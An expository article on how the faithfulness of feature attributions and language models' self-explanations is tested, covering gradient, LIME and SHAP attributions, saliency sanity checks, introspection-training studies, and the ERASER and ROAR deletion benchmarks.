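# Testing AI Self-Explanations: What Carries Over from the Evaluation of Feature Attributions

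## Feature attributions, self-explanations and what it means for them to be faithful

Feature attribution techniques aim to explain a machine learning model's output by giving each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it contributed. They spread in the 2010s, as neural networks grew too complex for anyone to see directly why they produced a given output. Around 2018, researchers began testing the attributions themselves, and many well-known methods did badly.

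Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also give self-explanations, which are accounts of their answers in ordinary prose. These are very easy to produce and usually read well, but they may not describe what the model did. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what led the model to its output.

### Scoring the words of one review

Suppose a model rates the film review "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" as positive with probability 0.90. An attribution method divides the credit for that 0.90 among the review's nine words.

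The simplest approach uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input value changes slightly. A language model represents each word as an embedding, a long list of numbers, so the gradient gives one score for each number. Users normally want one score per word, so *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) multiplies each gradient by the matching embedding value and combines the results.

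A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the current input, which can differ a good deal from how much the input contributed to the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. On the flat part the gradient is zero, although the input produced the whole rise. "Superb" could score near zero for the same reason, if stronger praise would no longer raise the probability. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result for the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". A simple recurrent network correctly rated it as very negative, but the gradients put all the weight on the second clause, which the network rated as positive when given that clause alone.

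Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which avoids the flat spot by starting from a neutral baseline. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of all zeros. Each input value's score is its difference from the baseline value, multiplied by its average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the review and its output on the baseline. If the output on the baseline is 0.50, the scores of the nine words add up to 0.40.

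LIME and SHAP need no access to the model's internals, because they work by removing words and recording what happens. Suppose, for illustration, that only "thin" and "superb" affect the answer, and that the model behaves like this:

| Words removed | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| "thin" | 0.96 |
| "superb" | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.50 |

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It makes many copies of the review with random words missing, collects the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear formula in which copies closer to the original count for more. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. If a copy missing one of the two words counts half as much as the original, and a copy missing both counts a quarter as much, "superb" scores +0.65 and "thin" −0.15. The formula then predicts 0.87 for the full review instead of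 the model's 0.90. Ribeiro and colleagues accept this kind of approximation because they want an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near one input.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from a base value and adds the words one at a time. A word's effect can depend on when it is added, so SHAP averages the effect over all possible orders. With a base value of 0.50 here, "superb" adds 0.46 if it comes first and 0.74 if it comes after "thin", so it scores +0.60. "Thin" takes away 0.34 if it comes first and 0.06 if it comes after "superb", so it scores −0.20. The two scores sum to 0.40, the total change from the base value.

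LIME and SHAP give different attributions here, though neither is wrong. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients splits the credit evenly if the baseline is (0, 0) and gives all of it to the second input if the baseline is (1, 0), and each result is correct for its baseline.

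### Explanations in the model's own words

A language model can give its reasons for the same rating in prose. If asked after it has answered, it might write a post-hoc explanation: "The review is positive because the praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot." It might instead write out some reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought: "The reviewer finds the plot thin. The main point follows 'but': the acting is superb. So the overall verdict is favourable."

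Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes post-hoc explanations from chains of thought by the order of generation. In the post-hoc case, the model draws an answer y from p(y | x), where x is the input, and then an explanation z from p(z | x, y). With a chain of thought, the model draws the reasoning r from p(r | x) and then y from p(y | x, r), so the answer depends on the reasoning as well as the input.

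Models can also imitate the older formats. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates this with a review of an expensive but useful product. The model can reason step by step towards a predicted purchase, list the words that mattered, or describe a changed review that would have reversed the prediction. The model generates all three as text, even the list of words, which looks like an attribution but involves no measurement.

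### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. Both prose explanations above are plausible, since most readers would give the same reasons. But suppose the model had learned from its training data that short reviews containing "but" are usually favourable. A faithful explanation would then cite the review's length and the word "but", and it would sound odd. The remark about the acting would still be a good reason for the rating, but it would not describe how the model reached it.

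Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human opinion should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone able to judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Explanations written by people are no better as a standard, because they record how a person would reason. A measured benefit to users is also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with it, even though the highlighting would describe nothing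 in the model.

This leaves evaluators with no known correct explanation to check against. Test photographs come with labels such as "cat" or "dog" for checking a model's predictions, but not with labels for the reasons behind those predictions. Anyone with the model's weights can inspect the computation, but it consists of a vast amount of arithmetic, and there is no agreed way to translate it into reasons. When an attribution looks wrong, the method may have failed, or the model may really depend on a strange feature. Sundararajan and colleagues add a third possibility, that the altered inputs used for checking have produced an artefact. They found no empirical test that could distinguish the three, so they defined formal properties that a method must satisfy. Agarwal and colleagues consider the problem worse for large language models, whose size and often proprietary weights rule out much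 of the direct analysis.

Evaluators therefore test for consequences that a faithful explanation ought to have, and some recent work defines faithfulness by one such consequence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts a new factor into the input and counts the explanation as faithful if it mentions the factor when the factor changed the decision and leaves it out otherwise. This is easy to measure, but it misses any influence too small to change the decision. If inserting "fairly" before "superb" lowered the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.70, the decision would still be "positive", so the word would count as having no influence and an explanation that mentioned it would count as unfaithful.

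### Four differences between the two kinds of explanation

An attribution comes from an algorithm that is separate from the model, so an evaluator can change the model, hold the algorithm fixed and see how the scores change. Randomisation tests rely on this when they scramble a model's learned weights. A self-explanation comes from the model under test, so damaging the model also damages its ability to explain itself.

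Asking for a self-explanation may alter the answer. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had ChatGPT classify film reviews and score the importance of every word. It classified 92% correctly with no explanation, 88% when the scores followed the answer and 85% when they came first. The sample was 100 sentences, so these gaps amount to three or four reviews each, and a decimal score for every word and punctuation mark is an unnatural request. The paper's point that a different prompt in effect makes a different model does not depend on the size of the gaps, so anyone who compares a self-explanation with LIME should run LIME under the same prompt.

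The form of the output also affects how an explanation can be tested. Deletion tests, which remove the highest-scoring words to see whether the prediction falls, need both the order and the size of the scores. "The praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot" gives neither, so somebody has to decide what it implies about words such as "but" or "acting". Asking the model for numbers only partly solves this. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT favoured round values such as 0.5 and 0.75. Their sentences averaged 18.2 words, but the scores took only 2.72 distinct values per sentence when they came before the answer and 5.69 when they came after it. So many words tied that the researchers had to pick at random which one to delete next. Unlike scores for individual words, though, prose can state relations between parts of the input. "Outweighs" describes how two clauses combine,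 and it implies something about what the model would do if the praise were fainter.

Attributions can only assign importance to the features they are given. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". No selection of image patches can express that reason, because the tone belongs to the whole picture. A self-explanation can name the tone, and it can also cite things that appear nowhere in the input, such as the fact that critics who praise the acting usually recommend the film. The drawback, Sun notes, is that an evaluator cannot delete a free-text explanation from the input and observe the effect on the prediction.

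The last difference applies only to chains of thought. An attribution has no effect on the prediction it explains, and neither does a post-hoc explanation, since the model writes it after answering. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can shape it, so evaluators can tamper with the reasoning, which has no parallel for attributions. But the reasoning may not have influenced the answer, since the model might have given the same rating from the review alone.

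### The assumptions behind the tests

Every test of faithfulness needs a premise that connects explanations to something observable. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the tests in use by 2020 and identified three such premises, without endorsing any of them.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it explains two identically behaving models differently. Researchers used this argument against attention weights, which are internal values that some had read as explanations. They trained networks to copy another network's predictions while producing different attention weights. The assumption also supports tests in which people try to reproduce a model's decisions from its explanations. The assumption is strong, because even two pupils can reach identical answers by different methods.

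Under the prediction assumption, which makes the same link within a single model, similar decisions on similar inputs mean similar reasoning. If replacing "superb" with "excellent" leaves the probability at 0.90, the explanation should barely change. One clear violation counts against a method, but confirming that a method never violates the assumption would require checking nearly the entire input space.

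The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Heat maps and deletion tests depend on this assumption. Even in the toy review, the words don't contribute independently, since "superb" contributes 0.46 on its own and 0.74 next to "thin".

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to how researchers used these premises. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so the two will always diverge on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. Declaring method after method unfaithful on that basis teaches little. Jacovi and Goldberg asked instead for graded measures of how faithful a method is on particular models, tasks and regions of the input space.

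### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

The opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, July 2026) argues that all three assumptions fail for large language models and that existing tests are therefore unsuitable for self-explanations. Some of its objections are stronger than others.

They cite nondeterminism as evidence against the model assumption. The same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input on different runs. This is a good reason to distrust a single run, but less clearly a reason to abandon the tests, because an evaluator can sample many runs, compare distributions and measure the variation.

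One objection to the prediction assumption is prompt sensitivity. Removing a comma can change a model's answer, so inputs that look alike to people may not be alike for the model. The assumption is safer from this objection than it first appears, because a method is unfaithful under its corollary only if it gives different explanations when both inputs and outputs are similar. If removing the comma changes the answer, the outputs are no longer similar, and a faithful explanation should mention the comma as a cause. Prompt sensitivity is a bigger problem for evaluators who assume that a small edit is harmless.

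The objection to linearity is the most fundamental. A language model can ignore its input and answer from what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to models that still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed. In the running example, deleting "superb" leaves "The plot is thin, but the acting is", and a model might infer from "but" that praise was coming. The rating would stay positive, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that "superb" had played no part in the original answer. The shortened sentence is also out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the text the model learned from, and the model may be responding to that difference. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged prediction can be real evidence against an explanation that credited the missing words, but it is hard to distinguish that case from one where the model filled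 the gap or reacted to an unusual input. Evaluators of attributions faced this problem before language models, and Sundararajan and colleagues raised it in 2017 about images with altered pixels.

These objections rest on a claim about the models themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that a language model has no access to the process that generates its outputs, so its explanations are unlikely to reflect real introspection. This claim is partly testable, because if its strongest form were true, a model's account of its own answer should be no more informative than one written by an outsider.

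Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, made that comparison with 18 models. Other language models, the observers, predicted how each model would answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation of its first answer. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors. Explanations by other models that had given the same answers helped less, even when those models were stronger. The related questions came from real records that differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age, which partly addresses the complaint about unnatural inputs.

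Mayne and colleagues interpret the result as a sign of privileged self-knowledge. It is evidence against the view that self-explanations are only an outsider's guess, but it does not show that a model inspects its own computation. A model that gives age a lot of weight when it answers may also tend to mention age when it explains, and such a shared tendency would produce the same result.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations mainly by actionability, meaning whether they help people make good decisions. They add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still depends on some way of measuring faithfulness.

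## Checking that an explanation depends on the model

An explanation of a model's output has to depend on the model. If the explanation stays the same when an evaluator swaps in a different model, it cannot describe how either model works. This is the minimum requirement for faithfulness, so it makes sense to test it first. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two such tests for image classifiers, and some widely used attribution methods failed.

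### Randomising the weights

A neural network computes its output in layers, and each layer has weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Adebayo and colleagues drew a saliency map for one image with a trained network, then replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and drew the map again for the same image. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. They called this cascading randomisation. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and kept all the others as trained, to find out which layers a map depended on.

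Changing a model's weights should change the explanation. For example, if a model with two inputs has the output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give a new explanation. The networks the researchers tested were much larger. They randomised one of them, Inception v3, which recognises objects in ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. Others classified handwritten digits from MNIST or small pictures of clothing.

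Plain gradients and GradCAM changed when the weights were randomized. GradCAM uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer and highlights broad regions of the image. Guided Backprop did not change, no matter how much of the network was randomized. It computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which produces cleaner pictures. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM by Guided Backprop, did not change either.

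When the researchers ranked pixels by their integrated gradients scores, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the network's top layers were random. It stayed high only if they ignored whether each score was positive or negative. Yet in the maps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random, so anyone judging by eye would have concluded that the map had barely changed. The outline survives because integrated gradients multiplies a gradient by the input. The product is zero where the image is black, whatever the gradient, and even a random gradient gives a large score where the image is bright.

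### Training on shuffled labels

The second test changes what the network learns. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of these labels right. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so the network could only memorise them, and on new images it did no better than chance. The researchers then used this network and one trained on the true labels to draw maps for the same test images.

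Adebayo and colleagues compare training on random labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. An explanation that looked the same afterwards could not have contained any information about how scans relate to diagnoses. Gradients changed substantially, and GradCAM's highlighted regions became more disconnected. Guided Backprop changed somewhat, but it still marked most of the digit as evidence, even though the network had memorised random labels. Integrated gradients again kept the shape of the digit while many scores changed sign, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake the result for a legitimate explanation.

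### The edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, using no model and no training data. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps of the same photographs and found them strikingly similar, especially the maps from Guided Backprop and its variants. The edges often fell on the object in the predicted class, so a viewer could easily take them as the reason for the prediction.

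The researchers traced part of the resemblance to the structure of image networks. They analysed a one-layer network that slides a 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring filter positions gave a positive result. In an even region this pattern is the same for every pixel, so the gradient is too. At an edge the pattern differs, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the filter has learned.

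A viewer can still learn something about the image or the network's architecture from a map like this. Adebayo and colleagues therefore judged methods by the task they are used for. Every method is insensitive to some changes, and an evaluator should reject a method that is insensitive to changes that matter for the task. Someone debugging a model, for example, needs an explanation that depends on what the model has learned.

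### Later corrections

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images had influenced the result. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a random network may well do the same. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sensitive to the model. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained model learns and which images the evaluator uses.

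Yona and Greenfeld removed the confounder by designing tasks in which a trained and an untrained network ought to give different maps. In one, each image paired an object from one group of five classes with an object from another, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the correct label was always the object from the first group. Guided Backprop highlighted both objects for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one. It also passed on ordinary digits, with a network trained to tell whether half of a digit was missing, and on digits next to a rectangle or circle. The evidence is a set of example maps that readers have to compare by eye, but the design of the tasks determines what a correct map looks like. Plain gradients also passed, so the results were no reason to prefer either method. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the requirement may be too weak to separate the methods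 in use.

The measurements have problems too, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and their output still feeds into the random layers, so a faithful map may keep some resemblance to the original. Gradient maps are also noisy, and two noisy maps will look dissimilar on most measures whether or not the model has changed. Even the original results depended on the measure. On the structural similarity index, which compares the visual structure of two images, GradCAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as Guided Backprop's did.

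Hedström and colleagues averaged each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image to reduce the noise. Gradient methods then looked less sensitive to randomisation, and Guided Backprop scored about the same as before. The gap between the most and least sensitive methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another, so noise accounts for only a small part of it.

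Their second variant measures the entropy ξ of each map instead of comparing the maps directly. Entropy is higher when the scores are more disordered. The variant computes (ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e), where e is the map for the trained network and ê is the map for a fully random one, and this value should be positive for a faithful method. It ranked Guided Backprop above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 order. One weakness is that it did not always rank a purely random attribution last. Hedström and colleagues also found that the maps from every method they tested changed to some degree, so all the methods would pass a test that only checks whether a map depends on the weights.

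None of these papers disputes that an explanation should depend on the model. The ranking of methods is much less certain, because it changes with the task, the order of the layers and the measure of similarity.

### Why random weights do not test a self-explanation

The weight test gives no information when applied literally to a language model, because randomising the weights also damages the model's ability to explain itself. A model with random weights produces unrelated word fragments, so every self-explanation would change completely and pass the test, whether or not it was faithful. Randomising only a few layers doesn't solve this, because nobody could tell how much of the change in the text came from a change in how the model decides and how much came from damage to its writing.

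A useful version of the test has to change how the model decides but leave it able to write. Suppose an evaluator trained the film-review model to rate every short review containing "but" as positive. The retrained model would still call "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" positive. If it still gave the praise for the acting as its reason, the explanation would have failed as Guided Backprop did in 2018.

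It matters in this example that the rating stays the same. If the change had turned the rating from positive to negative, the model would almost certainly have written a different explanation, since even a model with no knowledge of its own workings would look for reasons that fit the new answer. The test is informative when the reasons change and the answer does not, or when the explanation has to state something that the answer alone does not reveal. Two studies from 2026 meet the second condition. (Researchers can also edit single facts in a model, which gives pairs of models with a known difference.)

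### Do explanations follow a change in behaviour?

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to answer one kind of question about themselves. In the main task, the model saw a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: A" and had to say whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. Running the model with and without the hint gives the correct explanation. If it answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that the answer would change to B.

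They collected these replies from an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, and trained the same model to produce them. Training a model to explain also alters how it answers, so they added a penalty for departing from the original answers. The quantity that training minimises is

E[−log p_M(e | q)] + λ · E[KL(p_M₀(y | x) ‖ p_M(y | x))]

Here M is the model being trained, M₀ is the original model, q is the question about the hint, and e is the correct explanation. The first term falls as M gives e a higher probability. The second term measures how far M's answers y to ordinary inputs x have moved from M₀'s, and λ sets the weight of this term.

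The penalty limited the drift but did not stop it, so after training the model answered some questions differently from the original. For those questions, the training targets described the old behaviour, and the model had never seen an explanation of its new behaviour. A model that had only learned to reproduce its targets would have given the old explanations.

Where the two disagreed, the trained model mostly gave the new one, matching its current behaviour in 79% of cases. The figure was 82% in a second task, where the model judged people's conduct in stories from Reddit and had to say whether its verdict depended on the story being told in the first or third person. It was 63% in a third task, about whether a user's stated role would change a refusal. Four other models showed the same pattern on the hint task.

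One possible objection is that the model's behaviour had drifted towards something easier to explain. Guo and colleagues checked this by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen model to answer and explain as the drifted model did. The copy's explanations matched the drifted model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the drifted model's own explanations.

To look for a mechanism, they also took two prompts with the same hint, one where removing the hint changed the answer and one where it did not, and copied internal activations from one to the other at one layer and word position at a time. Where this shifted the answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89. The correlation was 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations did not follow its behaviour, and 0.20 in the original model. Herrewijnen and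 colleagues object that a self-explanation comes out of the same process as the prediction, with no separate information about that process. Here the shared process seems to have helped, because changing it affected both the answer and the explanation. The result is less consistent for the model's answer without the hint, which shifted together with the explanation in only one of the two directions of copying.

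The conditions for the effect are not well understood. When the researchers corrupted some of the training explanations, the effect held if at least 70% of them agreed with the model's current behaviour, but collapsed at 60%. It also persisted when all the explanations came from a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, even though the correct explanation was the same for both models in only 53% of cases. Accuracy fell to 69%, but the explanations still fitted the trained Qwen model best. So 70% is not a general threshold, and systematic disagreement may do less harm than random errors. Faster training increased the drift and widened the gap in favour of current behaviour. The researchers count this as evidence against their hypothesis that the effect depends on close agreement.

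Guo and colleagues ran the most direct counterpart of the 2018 tests by deliberately changing the model. They mixed in other training material, including ordinary chat logs, unusually warm and sympathetic replies and blunt refusals of harmful requests, but no explanations of the behaviour it produced. The changed model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than they fitted the original model's behaviour, and better than the explanations of a model trained without the extra material did. Side effects of training are what a developer would most want a model to report. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for testing changes of this kind because earlier studies mostly asked models about behaviour that the training data was built to produce.

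Self-explanation training can also aim to prevent drift. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used a similar penalty and kept the model's behaviour about as close to the original as it would be after compressing its weights from 16 to 4 bits each. Labels collected before training then stay valid. A model that has drifted is more useful to an evaluator, though, because the old and new explanations differ only if the model's behaviour has changed.

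The researchers had to train the models to give these explanations. Without the training, Qwen gave the right explanation only 14–18% of the time, even with examples in the prompt. Each model learned one task with one form of question, and its replies state what the answer would have been but not why. The results show that explanations in words can depend on the model in the required way, but they don't show that a chatbot's usual prose explanations do.

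### Removing what the model has learned

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, came closer to the layer-by-layer procedure of 2018. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a type of product, expressed as five weights between −100 and 100. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care a great deal about the noise of a washing machine and very little about its price. The models learned to choose between two products on a character's behalf from training data that included the choices but not the weights.

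The researchers then estimated what the model had learned in two ways. They inferred one set of weights from its choices and got the other by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it had weighted each attribute. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between the two sets. Because the preferences were random, the model could not produce a good report from common sense about washing machines.

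Models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the intended weights and those inferred from their choices. In the first round of training, only the largest model began to report its preferences with any accuracy, and it did so late in training. In a tuned version of that model, the correlation for choices rose from 0.82 after 1,000 training steps to 0.92 after 3,000, while the faithfulness of its descriptions rose from about 0.25 to 0.83. No training example included a request to describe its choices.

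The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters had clearly negative faithfulness scores. If their reports were unrelated to the preferences they had learned, the scores should have averaged about zero. The negative scores suggest that the reports did depend on those preferences but tended to get them backwards. Such reports would pass a test that checks only whether the explanation changes with the model. Adebayo and colleagues never claimed that passing showed more than this, but the difference between depending on the model and describing it accurately is easier to overlook when the explanation is a statement that can be true or false.

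Atkinson and colleagues had trained the models with adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to each layer while the original weights stayed fixed. Removing all the adapters from the 32-billion-parameter model therefore restores the ordinary Qwen model, which writes fluently but has no information about the characters. The researchers removed the adapters from its 64 layers in sequence, once from the bottom up and once from the top down, and measured the choices and the reports at each stage.

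In the faithful version, the effects of removal appeared five or six layers earlier than in the unfaithful one. The researchers suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for the later layers, which put information into words, to use it. An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports this. When the researchers trained all 40 layers, the model learned to choose but could not report its preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more faithful. Training only late layers gave scores around zero or below, so the smaller number of trainable weights does not explain the improvement.

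In their last experiment, they tested whether someone could recognise a faithful model without reading its reports. They prepared 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, with one faithful and one unfaithful model in each pair. They used integrated gradients to score how much each part of the adapter contributed to the choices, did the same for the reports, and compared the two sets of scores. The average similarity was 0.34 for faithful models and 0.08 for unfaithful ones, where 1 would mean identical patterns. Layer 38 contributed most to the reports in both kinds of model. It also contributed most to the choices in the faithful models, but layer 49 did in the unfaithful ones.

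Integrated gradients did poorly when judged by eye in 2018, so the check that followed is important. Atkinson and colleagues switched on only those parts of an adapter that had scored highest for one task and measured the effect on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. The method does not yet work for individual models, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Within a single model, similarity and faithfulness were weakly correlated across the 100 characters (0.20). The reports were also lists of five numbers about a deliberately simple decision rule, which is very different from a paragraph of reasons.

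### Shuffled labels and written explanations

There appears to be no published label-permutation test for written explanations. Researchers do shuffle labels in work on language models, but for other purposes. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to predict whether the model's answers to medical questions were correct. The probes scored 0.71–0.77 with real labels and 0.488 with shuffled labels, where 0.5 is chance. The shuffling tested the probes and left the language model unchanged.

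*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) examined models that produce an answer and a reason together. It tested whether the two were equally robust and relied on the same parts of the input. Models built on T5, an early text-generating system, passed both tests. The paper presents this as only a necessary condition, and a model that read the review once and then invented a suitable reason could also meet it.

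For a full test, an evaluator could fine-tune a language model on film reviews with shuffled labels until it had memorised nearly all of them, and then ask it to explain its ratings. The evaluator would compare these explanations with those of a model trained on the true labels, using only the reviews that both models had rated the same way, which would be about half of them if there were two possible labels. If both models wrote that a review was positive because it praised the acting, the first model's explanation could not be describing how it reached the rating, because it had memorised the rating.

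Some practical difficulties would remain. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) notes that networks learn random labels slowly and need specially chosen training settings. The fine-tuning would also have to preserve the model's writing and its general tendency to explain itself, perhaps with a penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used. Otherwise the problem with random weights would return in a milder form. The test would also need samples from several runs.

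One experiment by Guo and colleagues is close to this design. They wrote multiple-choice questions about invented science, such as which label the "Lomar schema" assigns to a "sorvian crystal specimen", and trained a model to give arbitrary answers that nothing it already knew could have suggested. The same model was learning to explain its use of hints, but only on ordinary questions. It correctly said what it would answer without the hint for 90.5% of the invented questions, and for 79.8% of a further set it had never seen. A model that had learned to explain but had not been trained on the invented science predicted this model's behaviour only at chance. Unlike a label-permutation test, the experiment left the model with no sensible reason to give. In the film-review version, the model would have a sensible-sounding reason available, and the test would show whether it avoided giving that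 reason.

### The counterpart of the edge detector

The edge detector showed how much of a convincing saliency map someone could produce from the image alone. The equivalent for a self-explanation is an explanation written by a second model that didn't make the decision. An evaluator gives the second model the review and the rating "positive" and asks for the reason. It will probably mention the praise for the acting. If the first model's explanation contains nothing more, nothing in it depends on how the first model decided.

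People can give explanations of this kind about themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs, then asked participants to explain their choice. Many did not notice the swap and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. They used much the same language as people explaining a real choice. A later study found that such reports also draw on evidence from the original decision, and that misleading feedback has the most influence when that evidence is weak. An explanation can therefore be partly a report and partly a guess, and it is worth measuring how much the report adds.

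*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) applied this kind of control to systems that translate a model's internal activations into sentences, testing whether they need the activations at all. On some of the tasks that researchers had used to evaluate such systems, a system given only the model's input did just as well. Good scores on those tasks therefore don't show whether the descriptions reveal the model's inner workings, just as edges in the right place don't show what a classifier has learned. Mayne and colleagues' comparison is more favourable to self-explanations, since a model's own explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models did.

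An explanation can be faithful even if an outsider would give the same one. If the praise for the acting produced the rating, an outsider's guess would match a faithful explanation. Yona and Greenfeld found the same problem with digits on an empty background. In both settings, evaluators need cases in which the obvious explanation is wrong. Ordinary film reviews usually don't provide such cases, but random preferences and invented science do, and so would a model that had memorised shuffled labels.

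## Removing the input words an explanation names

An explanation can depend on the model and still cite the wrong parts of the input, so deletion tests check the parts it cites. If "superb" is the reason for a positive rating, deleting that word should make the rating less positive. Most automatic tests of faithfulness already worked this way when DeYoung, Jain and colleagues published *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with two measures that later studies adopted.

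### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives to its predicted label for the input x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects. The two measures are:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the selected words are removed from the input, so a faithful explanation should score high. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, so a faithful explanation should score low.

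Suppose a second model also gives the running example a probability of 0.90 but, unlike the earlier one, also uses words other than "thin" and "superb". Deleting "superb" lowers the probability to 0.35, so an explanation that names only "superb" has a comprehensiveness of 0.55. Given "superb" alone, the model outputs 0.80, so the explanation's sufficiency is 0.10.

Long explanations have an unfair advantage. One that named all nine words would have a sufficiency of exactly zero, but nobody would learn anything from it. So when a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also do this with a random ranking for comparison, because almost any deletion does some damage.

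On film reviews, deleting words in LIME's order lowered the probability by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.142 for gradients, 0.129 for attention weights and 0.058 for the random ranking. Attention weights agreed best with the words that human readers had marked as evidence, so the most plausible ranking was not the most faithful by this measure. The contrast was sharper on articles about clinical trials, where attention weights scored 0.506 for agreement with people and the random ranking scored 0.014. Yet deleting the words with the highest attention weights left the prediction almost unchanged.

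### Damaged inputs

A fall in probability may come from the loss of evidence or from the model's reaction to an out-of-distribution input.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the second effect can be. Their ResNet-50 image classifier recognised 76.68% of ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. About 63 of the 76 percentage points lost at first were therefore due to the unfamiliar inputs rather than to the loss of useful information.

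A deletion test without retraining can therefore give a bad explanation a good score. Any method that selects pixels whose removal makes an image look strange will seem to have found the important ones.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues built their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), around this finding. An evaluator applies it as follows:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
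2. Replace the top-ranked 10% with the average colour, then repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train a new network from scratch on each damaged training set, five times over, because training runs vary.
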